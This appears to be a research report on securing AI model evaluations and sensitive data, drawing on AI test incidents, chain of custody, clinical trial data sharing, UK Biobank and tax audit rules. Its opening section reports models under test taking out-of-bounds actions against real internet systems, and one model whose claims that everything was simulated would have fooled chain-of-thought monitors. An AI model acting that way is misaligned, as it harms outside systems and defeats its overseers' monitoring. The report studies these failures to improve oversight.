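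In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. At Irregular, Anthropic counted six such runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted runs from a wide range of tests, whereas UK AISI gave every run a connection and set a very hard task. In some UK AISI runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The 19 actions were not independent, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Even so, the UK AISI result suggests that out-of-bounds behaviour need not be rare when a capable model has a hard task, an open connection and no filters.

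UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding finer controls on what the models can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

### Why these failures happen

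The organisation responsible for a failure was often not the first to notice it.

| Case | Role of the organisation | What it lost control of | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | Assessor | A key to public models | Its own staff, after about three weeks |
| METR, May | Assessor | Unpublished evaluation data, though apparently nobody took any | An independent security researcher |
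| Braintrust | Software vendor | AI providers' keys | Someone who reported suspicious behaviour |
| Mythos Preview | Vendor to Anthropic | Use of a restricted model | Unclear; Bloomberg made it public |
| Comet | Software vendor | 29 of its own keys | An AI provider |
| Irregular | Assessor | The actions of models under test | Anthropic, up to seven months later |
| UK AISI | Assessor | The actions of models under test | Its own security team, after about three days |

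UK AISI found its problem much sooner than Irregular's came to light, although its monitoring was not designed to find it. UK AISI was monitoring what left its network, which works even if nobody has predicted how a model will misbehave. The table probably makes detection look better than it is, because it includes only failures that someone noticed and disclosed.

At Irregular, nobody had clear responsibility for checking the connection. Anthropic's prompt described the environment, and Irregular ran the machines. Either company could have tested whether the machines reached the internet, but neither did so thoroughly enough. If they had written down beforehand whether the connection should be open and who would verify it, they would probably have found the misunderstanding before the first run. Irregular now plans to agree on each test's setup with its customers and document it.

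Responsibility was divided at UK AISI too, though less obviously. The developers had trusted it to turn off their filters, and UK AISI had decided to allow internet access. Each decision had a sensible purpose, but the danger came from combining them. OpenAI has since said it will review how it assesses requests for internet access and lowered safeguards.

Checking whether a test environment is sealed is also much easier than searching for the consequences afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six bad ones. Even a reviewer who read one of the six could have missed the problem. Irregular found that the attacks usually came late, often after hundreds of steps,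 in records full of hacking that the test was supposed to produce. Someone who tried to open an outside website from the test machine would have found the fault in minutes.

A prompt cannot replace that check. In July, Anthropic argued that its models had attacked real systems mainly because they had false information about their surroundings. It took a harsher view in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model stopped taking harmful actions only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes its models' reasoning in these incidents as biased and their behaviour as reckless. It also found that chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. An assessor therefore needs to monitor network traffic as well as the model's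 reasoning.

Old credentials caused security problems at several organisations. Comet's intruder used an account that nobody needed any more, and LiteLLM's attacker used a key that the company knew it had exposed. At UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's model had left in public view. Automatic expiry would have helped in some of these cases. If LiteLLM's key had expired after three months, it would have been useless by October. Expiry would have helped METR less, because its attacker started using the key soon after stealing it. A one-week limit might have cut three weeks of misuse to one, but only a spending alert or a secure server could have stopped it sooner.

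Developers also share suppliers, so a single mistake can affect several of them. Irregular's open connection led to incidents with models from three competing companies. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the incidents drew attention to a start-up that top AI labs trust. But a shared supplier can warn its other customers once someone finds the fault. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, whereas three separate assessors with the same fault might each have had to find it themselves. Developers can count on such warnings only if their contracts allow the assessor to tell one customer about a problem it found while working for another.

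The investigations are now adding to the concentration of sensitive information at METR. It has agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. UK AISI also wants METR to review its case. METR is a sensible choice because it knows the models and did not run the tests. But the work will also give it detailed records of successful attacks and of weaknesses at the organisations involved, only months after hackers probed its own systems.

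## Chain of custody for model files and data

METR may end up holding sensitive transcripts from its investigation of Anthropic, and at some point it will have to account for every copy. Police forces and forensic laboratories account for evidence by keeping a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item, when, in what condition and under whose authority.

### What the record contains

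Under NIST's 2025 guidance on physical evidence, the record should at least identify the item and name everyone who collected, transferred or received it. It should also give the time of each movement and each opening of the package, the storage location, and the reason for holding the item. Handlers seal packages with tape that tears if anyone tampers with it. Before an item leaves storage, someone must authorise the release, and the person handing it over must check the recipient's identity. Custodians follow up on items that are due back, compare their stock with the record, and ideally have two people present when they destroy an item.

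The record also covers anything taken from the original item, such as a piece of cloth cut out for DNA testing. An assessor who makes a quantised or fine-tuned version of a model should likewise log that version as a separate item.

Even organisations that routinely handle evidence leave gaps in how they track it. In NIST's survey, 96 per cent of respondents said their organisation recorded an item's movements, but only 66 per cent said it recorded the reasons. Thirteen per cent said their organisation never carried out a full inventory.

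CISA's *Chain of Custody and Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2023) defines a break in the chain as a period when control of an asset is uncertain and actions taken on it are unaccounted for. After a break, the owner may be unable to prove that the data stayed confidential. CISA suggests replacing an asset if the owner cannot re-establish the chain. A developer can replace an exposed password, but replacing an exposed model would mean training a new one.

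A break in the chain of custody is harder to notice with digital files. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), an international standard, distinguishes collection (taking the physical device) from acquisition (copying the data). Guttman, White and Walraven point out in *Digital Evidence Preservation* (2022) that a copy can be perfect. This is useful in court, but it also means that a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

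### The lost child benefit discs

In October 2007, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, posted two discs to the National Audit Office, which audits government departments. According to Out-Law News (2008), the discs contained details of 25 million child benefit recipients. They never arrived, and nobody has found them.

The Treasury commissioned Kieran Poynter, chairman of the accountancy firm PwC, to investigate. Poynter's *Review of information security at HM Revenue and Customs* (2008) traces the loss to an earlier transfer in March 2007. The NAO wanted to draw its own random sample of that year's new and terminated claims. Its auditor told HMRC that he did not need addresses, bank details or information about parents, and asked if HMRC could remove them to make the file smaller.

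HMRC had already made a full scan of the system, covering about seven million claimants, for its own fraud checks. An official replied that the department should use data it already held rather than pay for extra scans or filters. She had received an estimate of £15,000 for a new extract, though a colleague thought the true figure was closer to £5,000. She expected HMRC's statisticians and the auditor to discuss cutting down the data at a meeting the next day, but nobody put it on the agenda. Software already on a computer in the same office could have produced the sample at almost no cost.

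The auditor told Poynter's team he felt he was "getting it all" or "getting nothing". He took the full scan, kept the discs at home over a weekend and passed them to KPMG, an accountancy firm helping with the audit. The discs then went into a safe at the NAO, and he returned them in April. An HMRC email before the handover mentioned only that someone at the NAO would process the data.

In October, the auditor asked for the full scan again, for continuity with March, and wanted the discs delivered "as safely as possible". An HMRC official put them in the internal post on 18 October, wrongly believing that it was secure and traceable. The same courier also ran a tracked service for HMRC. A second set went by tracked delivery on 24 October and arrived the next day. HMRC did not file a security report on the missing discs until 8 November, three weeks after posting them.

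HMRC had skipped several steps of a proper chain of custody:

- No senior manager authorised the release, although HMRC's own guidance required it. Junior staff wrongly believed that the NAO had an absolute right to any data it wanted.
- Nobody limited the data to what the auditor needed.
- Nobody recorded the package's movements, so searchers could not tell where it had disappeared.
- Nobody raised a formal alert when the discs failed to arrive on 19 October.

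HMRC kept the password separate from the discs and planned to send it only after the NAO confirmed receipt. But the encryption was weak, and all the files shared one seven-character password made of letters and digits. Even if it used both upper and lower case, there were only 62⁷ (about 3.5 trillion) possibilities. A machine that tried a billion a second would try them all in about an hour, but would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key.

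Poynter found no evidence of malice. His account is more certain about HMRC than about the NAO, because his team did a full forensic examination only at HMRC. The same mistake could easily recur in AI assessments. An assessor might ask for a small set of transcripts and receive the whole archive because that is easier for the developer to send.

### Hashes and logs

A cryptographic hash serves as a seal for a file. It is a short string of bits calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. With the common SHA-256 algorithm, the hash is 32 bytes long, even for a one-terabyte model. The developer calculates the hash before sending the file and gives it to the assessor by a separate route. The assessor then repeats the calculation on the file that arrives and checks that the hashes match.

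If the two hashes match, the assessor has the same file that the developer hashed. A match does not rule out copying, because copying a file does not change it.

Hashes also protect the assessor. If the developer later releases a different model, the assessor can show that the released model is not the one it tested, as long as both sides recorded the original hash and an independent party can hash the released file. An assessor can also give the developer the hash of a secret test before the evaluation, and later prove that it did not change the questions after seeing the results.

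Guttman and colleagues describe several ways that tampering can escape a hash check. Someone can alter the file before anyone hashes it, or replace both the file and the stored hash. Two older algorithms, MD5 and SHA-1, also allow an attacker to create two different files with the same hash. Handlers should therefore calculate the hash as early as possible, with a current algorithm, and store it where no one handling the file can change it.

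A hash mismatch may only mean that the file was accidentally damaged. Separate hashes for parts of the file help locate the problem. If a developer splits a one-terabyte model into 1,000 blocks and one block fails the check, the developer needs to investigate and resend only one gigabyte.

Hashes can protect the custody log too. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each new hash from the previous hash and the new log entry:

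*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here H is the hash function, *eᵢ* is the new entry and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes an old entry, every later hash changes. The holder of the log could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to the other party after each entry. An email is enough. Guttman and colleagues think the overhead of a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain, is too large for most evidence units.

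A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect changes to recorded events, but not events that nobody recorded. The system that opens the file should therefore log each access and send the entry straight to a server where the file's users cannot edit it.

### Keys and release

Encryption can keep a file confidential even if someone steals it. Guttman and colleagues call it the strongest protection against disclosure of stored data. If the developer releases the key only after the assessor confirms receipt of the encrypted file, anyone who intercepts the file on the way cannot use it, provided the key is strong and nobody intercepts it too.

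The developer can also split the key so that no single person can release it. The simplest way is to generate a random string *A* as long as the key *K* and calculate a second string, *B*:

*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key, but *A* ⊕ *B* recovers *K*. If two employees each hold one string, both have to take part in a release. Ideally, software combines the strings without displaying the key, since anyone who sees the key could photograph or memorise it.

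A two-person rule should apply to every new copy. HMRC reportedly required two senior managers to sign the form that ordered the original child benefit scan, but it had no such requirement when staff copied the same data for the NAO. Two signatures show only that two people approved the release, and those people may not have checked what was in the package.

### Marks that identify a recipient

If several assessors receive the same model, the developer can give each a slightly different copy. It might change selected weights by amounts too small to affect the model's performance and record which pattern went to which assessor. For a document, it could vary the wording or spacing. If a copy leaks, the developer looks for the pattern to identify which assessor received that copy. Each marked copy has its own hash, so the developer must record a separate hash for every recipient.

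A match shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. A hacker may have stolen it from the assessor, or the developer may have kept a duplicate that leaked. The developer can strengthen its evidence by deleting its own marked copy after the assessor confirms receipt.

Someone who knows about the marks may be able to remove them. Quantising or further training changes the weights and can damage a mark embedded in them. Two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences and alter them. Marks are therefore more useful against a careless or opportunistic leaker than against a skilled thief, and a missing mark does not rule anyone out as the source.

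### Return and deletion

At the end of an assessment, the assessor has to return or destroy what it received. US tax law, for example, requires tax officials to return source code after an audit. Returning a digital file is meaningful only if the recipient also deletes every copy it made.

Ordinary delete commands usually remove only the directory entry that points to a file and leave the contents on the drive. NIST's draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (July 2025) defines sanitisation, or proper erasure, as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". An assessor that expects a government to search its discarded drives should therefore use a stronger method than an assessor worried about a casual buyer.

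The assessor can then issue a certificate of erasure. Blancco, which sells erasure software, recommends that the certificate list each device's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the erasure method used. Blancco also distinguishes between confirming that the erasure process finished and confirming that the data is gone. Both checks apply only to the devices on the certificate. The developer has to take the assessor's word that there are no other copies, though a signed statement may help the developer in court if it proves false.

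Cryptographic erasure requires less trust in the assessor. If a drive has only ever held an encrypted model, destroying the key makes the model unreadable, including in any encrypted backups. A developer that controls the only key can do this itself. But every copy of the key must be destroyed, including those in backups and recovery systems, as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-88* explains in its summary of an earlier edition of the NIST guidelines.

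The method fails if anyone has saved a decrypted copy. An ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and its software may write the decrypted weights to a temporary file or a crash report without the user noticing. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running, can help the developer release the key only to software that doesn't save such copies.

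### The log of one checkpoint

Suppose a developer sends an encrypted checkpoint to an assessor for a month of testing. The log might contain these entries:

| Date | Entry | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Two named managers approve the checkpoint, its purpose and a deletion date of 30 June | An unauthorised release, or more material than the assessor requested |
| 1 June | The developer marks and encrypts the copy, then records hashes of the file before and after encryption | A later substitution or corruption |
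| 1 June | A courier collects the drive; the log gives its serial number, tracking number and expected arrival on 2 June | A late or missing drive |
| 2 June | A named custodian checks the physical seal and the encrypted file's hash | Tampering or damage on the way |
| 2 June | The developer releases the key to one approved machine, which decrypts the file and checks the second hash | A key request from another machine, or the wrong model inside the encrypted file |
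| 2–28 June | The machine records who opens the model and when | Use by an unapproved person or at an unexpected time |
| 15 June | Two people compare all known copies with the log | A missing drive or an unrecorded backup |
| 29 June | The developer destroys every copy of the key | A key left in a backup, if staff check the backups |
| 30 June | Two people erase the drives and list their serial numbers | A drive that the log includes but the certificate does not |

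Each entry helps only if someone acts on it. If the drive has not arrived by the evening of 2 June, the system should alert a named person at each organisation. A similar alert at HMRC could have prompted a formal search on 19 October, 20 days before anyone filed the security report.

Suppose an approved researcher opens the model as usual on 10 June and saves the decrypted weights to a personal drive. The access log shows an ordinary session, the hashes still match, and the inventory on 15 June finds every copy the custodian knows about. Destroying the key has no effect on the decrypted copy, and the deletion certificate is accurate for the drives it lists but doesn't include the personal drive.

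None of the entries would reveal this theft. To stop it, the assessor would have to block portable drives and limit what can leave the machine over the network. The developer might trace the weights to this assessor through the mark if the researcher published them, but might never find out about a private sale.

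## How clinical trial data is shared and protected

Custody records cannot stop people from copying files they are allowed to open. Drug companies face the same problem when they share clinical trial data. They hold patients' medical records from the trials and commercial secrets, such as how they make a drug. Regulators see nearly all of this material, and the law punishes their staff for disclosing it. Independent researchers see less, and they increasingly have to analyse the data on a system that does not let them download patients' records.

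### What regulators receive and publish

An application to sell a new drug includes the trial protocols, a report on each study and details of manufacturing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also receives individual patients' records in electronic form and can rerun the company's analyses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied on the study reports, but it has set up a pilot that uses individual patients' records.

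Under US law, an FDA employee who reveals a company's trade secret commits a crime. Any federal employee who discloses confidential business information without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. EU law binds EMA's staff, committee members and outside experts to professional secrecy, even after they leave. A company therefore doesn't need to negotiate a confidentiality agreement with each reviewer.

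Inspectors visit hospitals and companies to check the submitted results against the original records. FDA rules let inspectors read and copy trial records, and European inspectors can also take copies. Under the FDA rules, a doctor running a trial does not have to reveal patients' names unless the inspector needs to study particular cases more closely or suspects that the patients or results are not genuine.

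EMA later publishes part of the file under Policy 0070. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* lists study reports, protocols, sample forms and statistical methods among the published material. The policy also provides for publishing patient-level data, but EMA has indicated that this is unlikely to start soon. Policy 0043 covers documents that people request individually.

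EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* covers anonymising patients' data and redacting staff members' personal details and commercial secrets. The company proposes the commercial redactions and must explain, for each one, how disclosure would harm its economic interests. EMA then decides whether to accept them. Certara, which helps companies prepare these documents, warns that EMA will reject redactions of whole paragraphs or pages, or of anything already public.

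EMA accepts very few commercial redactions. In the first year of Policy 0070, it allowed them on 134 of 1.3 million pages, according to *Preparing for EMA policy 0070* (2024) by ICON, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Drug companies may still have many secrets, because the policy covers clinical documents and the manufacturing details are elsewhere in the application. Companies also know that EMA will publish their clinical reports, so they can leave secrets out of them.

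### The cyberattack on EMA

In December 2020, while assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines, EMA disclosed that it had suffered a cyberattack. It found that the attackers had breached only one IT application, but that they had mainly targeted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines and had opened documents belonging to other organisations. Pfizer and BioNTech, which had developed a vaccine together, and their competitor Moderna acknowledged that the attackers had accessed documents from their submissions (Mezher, 2021, *Cyberattack*).

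In January 2021, EMA confirmed that some of the companies' documents had appeared online. The leak also included EMA's confidential emails from November about its vaccine evaluations. EMA found that the attackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines".

A custodian can't easily disprove an altered leak without publishing the confidential original. A cryptographic hash would help only a little. If EMA had given an independent party the hash of each email before the attack, it could have shown that a leaked version differed from the original, but not which sentences the attackers had changed.

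The companies could not have prevented the breach by improving their own security, because the attackers took the documents from EMA. They could not have withheld the documents either, since they needed EMA's approval to sell their vaccines in the EU. In its updates that winter, EMA did not explain how the attackers got in or what it had changed as a result, so other custodians can learn little from them about prevention. The agency kept working throughout, and the EU authorised two vaccines around the turn of the year.

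### How researchers obtain patients' records

Independent researchers can apply for patient-level data through several platforms. Vivli is a non-profit whose members include drug companies and research groups. The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project reviews requests for data from Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug business. A group of companies including GSK, Novartis and Bayer created ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com.

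An applicant first submits a research proposal. YODA requires a defined analysis plan and rejects requests to use data for litigation or commercial purposes, according to the data statement in *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, a report on a Janssen trial. A company may also make researchers wait before applying. Roche accepts requests 18 months after completing the study report and, where appropriate, after regulators finish their review, according to *Camonsertib in DNA damage response-deficient advanced solid tumors*. By then, the results are probably less useful to a competitor, but someone testing an AI model before its release cannot wait that long.

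A panel then reviews the proposal. For Roche's data, an independent panel considers the risk that someone could re-identify patients. Companies appear to differ in how much control they keep. Bayer takes no part in the panel's decisions, according to *Safety and tolerability of long-term treatment with darolutamide*. But a group of trial methodologists warned in *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency’s “Consultation on proposals for legislative changes* that on both Vivli and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the company that produced the data may refuse a request. Such a company could block a researcher likely to criticise its drug.

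If the panel approves the request, the researcher's institution signs a data use agreement. The agreement usually limits use of the data to the approved project and forbids the researchers from sharing it or trying to identify patients. Roche also forbids them from linking one patient's anonymised records across different sources, because each source may add a detail that helps to identify the person. Researchers can still combine data from separate groups of patients. *Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials*, for example, used data from nine companies.

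The company removes names and other direct identifiers before it shares the data. It may also replace exact ages with ranges, shift dates, or delete rare details that could together identify someone. These changes make the data less useful for some research. For example, a study of how a drug works in very old patients needs their exact ages.

The researcher then analyses the data in a secure research environment, a workspace from which they cannot download patients' records. They can bring in their own software and take out results, such as tables and graphs. In a well-run environment, trained staff or software check each file before it leaves, a step called output checking.

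The platform closes the workspace when the project ends. Roche allows access for up to 24 months. Because the researcher never had a copy of the records, the platform does not have to rely on the researcher's promise to delete them.

Researchers typically wait a few months for access through Vivli, and longer if many companies contribute data, according to *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*. The workspace is free for 365 days, and then Vivli charges by the day, so a two-year project must pay for its second year. YODA's median response time of 15 days isn't comparable with Vivli's wait because it covers answering inquiries, not providing data. The trial methodologists noted that ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com had received fewer requests than expected and that some researchers who gained access never opened the data. They did not establish whether delays were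 the reason.

### How two safe tables can reveal one patient

Output checkers often reject tables with very small groups, because a table showing that one patient in a small town had a rare disease could identify that person. But two tables that each pass this test can together reveal someone's medical history.

Suppose a researcher exports a table showing that 40 of the 200 patients in a trial had a heart attack, then later exports the same table for patients under 90, which shows 39 heart attacks. If only one patient was 90 or older, the difference reveals that this patient had a heart attack. A neighbour who knows that a 93-year-old took part in the trial could then identify the patient. If the second table had also shown 40 heart attacks, the two tables would have revealed that the patient did not have one.

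In general, if *S* is a group of patients and *i* is one member of it, then:

count(*S*) − count(*S* without *i*) = *xᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if patient *i* had the event and 0 if not. A minimum group size does not prevent this, because both groups can be as large as the checker likes.

Averages leak information in the same way. If the average blood pressure of 100 patients is 130.0, and the average without one of them is 129.6, that patient's blood pressure was about (100 × 130.0) − (99 × 129.6) = 169.6. Because each average is rounded to one decimal place, this estimate could be wrong by up to 10 points either way. If the researcher exported the averages to three decimal places, the error would be at most 0.1 points.

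Rounding gives some protection when two groups differ by one patient. If the platform rounds counts to the nearest five, 40 and 39 both become 40, which hides the difference. But 43 becomes 45 and 42 becomes 40, so someone who knows that the groups differ by one patient can work out the true counts. If that patient had the event, this happens for one in five possible totals. The platform could add random noise instead, but this makes the results less accurate, and anyone who can repeat the same query many times with fresh noise can average it out.

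The checker also has to compare each new table with earlier ones. A project that exports 1,000 tables has 499,500 possible pairs, and another research team working on the same data may already have published a table that reveals patient information when combined with a new one. An analysis plan that requires researchers to specify their patient groups in advance makes this easier, because the checker can look for groups that differ by only a few people before anyone produces a table.

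### The UK Biobank listings

In 2026, UK Biobank participants' data appeared for sale online, which shows what can happen without output checking. UK Biobank is a long-term health study of 500,000 volunteers rather than a clinical trial, but it shares data in a similar way. On 14 April, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned by email that someone was offering the data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) reported that on 23 April the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament about three such listings.

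The fullest account is the June report of an oversight committee that UK Biobank set up (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants, including one that advertised records for all 500,000.

A postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital had used a colleague's login to export the data behind that listing. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had also used a registered researcher's account. Neither was registered on the project. UK Biobank has not fully explained the remaining listing. It traced a screenshot in the listing to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but traced the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

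UK Biobank could trace the data by matching the coded participant identifiers to the projects that had received them. The identifiers did not show who had taken the data, and the marks in an assessor's copy of a model have the same limitation. Staff had to ask the hospitals and could not independently verify their answers.

UK Biobank had blocked downloads of participants' data from its online research platform in 2024, with limited exceptions, by marking its data files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible for the listings modified the data inside the platform and then exported it.

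The campaign group medConfidential had pointed out the gap a month before the tip-off. Its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) said the platform was operating "seemingly without output checking" and that nobody had independently assessed it against the Five Safes, a widely used test for sharing sensitive data. UK Biobank was already procuring an automated checking system but did not expect it to be ready until early 2027.

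The UK government's July 2026 guidance on genomic data focuses on the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank had said it followed the framework, but the listings exposed weaknesses in how it applied several of the tests.

| Test | What it asks | UK Biobank's approach | What the incident showed |
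|---|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Could someone identify a person from the data? | It removed names, addresses and other identifiers | UK Biobank knows of nobody who was identified |
| Safe projects | Is the purpose appropriate? | It approved only health research in the public interest | People offered data from approved projects for sale |
| Safe people | Can the custodian trust the users? | It vetted researchers | Unregistered people used colleagues' accounts |
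| Safe settings | Does the workspace prevent misuse? | It relied on contracts, and later also on its platform | People could export altered copies of the data |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal a person? | It reviewed researchers' publications | Nobody checked the files that left the platform |

Reviewing publications was a poor substitute for checking files, because someone who plans to sell data has no reason to publish a paper about it.

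UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through the listings, but it admits that it does not know the sellers' motives. It learned of the listings only from the tip-off, because its own monitoring had missed them. All five members of the oversight committee already served on other UK Biobank committees, though an outside risk expert advised them. The widely repeated claim that the data included genome sequences appears to be wrong. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reported it, but the committee described tables of data, and UK Biobank had never allowed anyone to download whole genomes.

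UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that person's help. This is only moderately reassuring, because someone who secretly identified a participant would be unlikely to report it. The committee complained of "a lack of hard evidence" on the risk and recommended outside research.

### Closing the gaps

UK Biobank suspended the whole platform on 23 April. In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, promised a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. A size limit can stop someone from taking the entire database, but not a small and sensitive part of it. One yes-or-no answer for each of 500,000 people, such as whether they have ever had depression, takes up 62.5 kilobytes. Adding a four-byte identifier for each person brings the file to about 2 MB.

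The oversight committee said that the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs. The checks will be manual at first, but UK Biobank wants an automated system because it estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. The software will have to handle files that are hard to inspect, such as AI models. The committee warned that if researchers train a model on participants' records, someone may be able to prompt it to reproduce them. A checker who looks only for tables of patients would miss records stored in a model's weights.

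Output checks cannot recover data that researchers downloaded in earlier years. UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data before it changed its policy, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted theirs. Some researchers have also accidentally posted participants' data on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while publishing their analyses. UK Biobank's contracts allow it to audit deletion, and the committee now wants it to do so, starting with the riskiest cases.

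Many researchers had kept downloaded data for practical reasons. When UK Biobank moved to its platform in 2024, researchers abroad who worked with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank granted exemptions, and about 200 institutions still had one when the committee reported. The exemptions kept that research going but left more copies of the data outside UK Biobank's control.

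The suspension stopped analyses midway. Researchers complained about missed thesis deadlines, funding milestones at risk and the lack of a reopening date. UK Biobank first told them to expect access again in early May, a date the committee later called unrealistic. The chief executive announced a phased reopening from September, extended every project by six months and also extended researchers' computing credits (Collins, 2026, in *UKB-RAP*). UK Biobank had already agreed to pay for data storage during the closure.

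Under this plan, researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download results. On 14 September, while the platform was still closed, one researcher asked whether they could at least continue their analyses there. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* made access conditional on an outside security review, approval from the public bodies that supply health records, and proof that each institution had deleted data from finished projects.

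On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they will be able to export from the platform.

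## How tax audits protect returns and source code

For years, UK Biobank relied mainly on contracts to stop researchers from passing on data. The US tax system also relies on criminal law. Tax officials and their contractors can go to prison for leaking what they see, including people's incomes, companies' accounts and sometimes the source code of commercial software. The source code rules are especially relevant to AI because Congress wrote them for outsiders who need to examine a company's software but should not keep it.

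### The duty to keep returns secret

Section 6103 (*Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*) of the Internal Revenue Code, the main federal tax law, makes tax returns confidential unless an exception allows disclosure. It also protects "return information", such as a taxpayer's identity, income, debts and tax payments. One exception, section 6103(n), lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share data with contractors who help to administer taxes. Other exceptions cover recipients such as state officials and child support agencies. Many of these recipients, like federal employees, must keep the data confidential even after their access ends.

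Anyone covered by this duty who wilfully discloses a return can face up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* extends this offence to contractors' staff and former employees. Looking at a return without permission is a separate crime, even if the person tells nobody. Victims can sue for $1,000 per unauthorised disclosure or, if it is more, their actual losses plus punitive damages in serious cases.

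The IRS's Publication 1075, *Tax Information Security Guidelines For Federal, State and Local Agencies*, sets more practical rules for outside agencies that receive federal tax data and for their contractors. The contents list in Tax Notes' *IRS Releases Publication 1075 (11/2016), Tax Information Security Guidelines* (2016) follows the duties in section 6103(p)(4), which requires recipients to keep records, store the data securely, restrict access, report to the IRS and dispose of the data properly. The IRS's Office of Safeguards reviews whether they comply. The IRS publishes the test procedures for these reviews, so agencies can find and fix weaknesses beforehand.

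The IRS has no direct authority to inspect agencies that receive taxpayer data with the taxpayer's consent under section 6103(c), according to *Security of Taxpayer Information* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO asked Congress to consider granting that authority, but nobody had introduced a bill by February 2026. An AI developer is in a stronger position because it can refuse to send anything until the assessor agrees to inspections.

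### When an auditor can demand source code

An auditor who doubts a figure on a tax return may want to see how the company's software calculated it. Section 7612, which Congress added to the tax code in 1998, limits when the IRS can demand the software's source code (U.S. Code, *Special procedures for summonses for computer software*, 2020). The limits apply to software for accounting, tax planning, tax return preparation, or tax compliance. The law's definition of source code includes the programmers' notes and design documents.

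The IRS can demand part of this code only if it meets three conditions:

- It cannot otherwise reasonably check an item on the return, either from the taxpayer's records or by running the program with the relevant data.
- It identifies the part of the code it needs with reasonable specificity.
- It decides that its need for the code outweighs the risk of someone leaking trade secrets.

Applied to AI, the first condition would require an assessor to try black-box tests before asking for white-box access. The second would stop the assessor from asking for everything just because some of it might be useful.

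The IRS initially decides whether its need outweighs the risk. If it goes to court to enforce a demand, any party can ask for a hearing on whether the IRS has met the conditions, and the judge can order the parties to keep the material under seal.

A software owner cannot block an audit by stalling. If the IRS decides that it needs the runnable program and its data to check an item on a tax return, it can formally request them from the taxpayer and the owner. If it has not received them after 180 days, it no longer has to prove the first two conditions for demanding source code, but it must still weigh the risk to trade secrets. A similar rule for AI would need a much shorter deadline, since some assessors have had less than a week to test a model.

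The three conditions do not apply to criminal tax investigations or to software that a taxpayer developed mainly for its own use, so an AI company's internal training code would probably not qualify for this protection, even if it counted as tax software.

### What happens to the code during an audit

Section 7612 also restricts what the IRS can do with software it obtains during an audit. IRS lawyers advised examiners that they must follow these safeguards for a taxpayer's custom-designed proprietary software as well as for tax programs. The safeguards might not cover model weights, because the definition of software includes only code and related documents.

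| Subject | Requirement | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The IRS may use the software only for that taxpayer's audit, related appeals and court cases, and criminal tax inquiries. It may not decompile or disassemble it | A court case could keep the software in use for years |
| People | The IRS must give the taxpayer and the owner a written list, in advance, of everyone who will have access | The owner has no explicit right to reject anyone |
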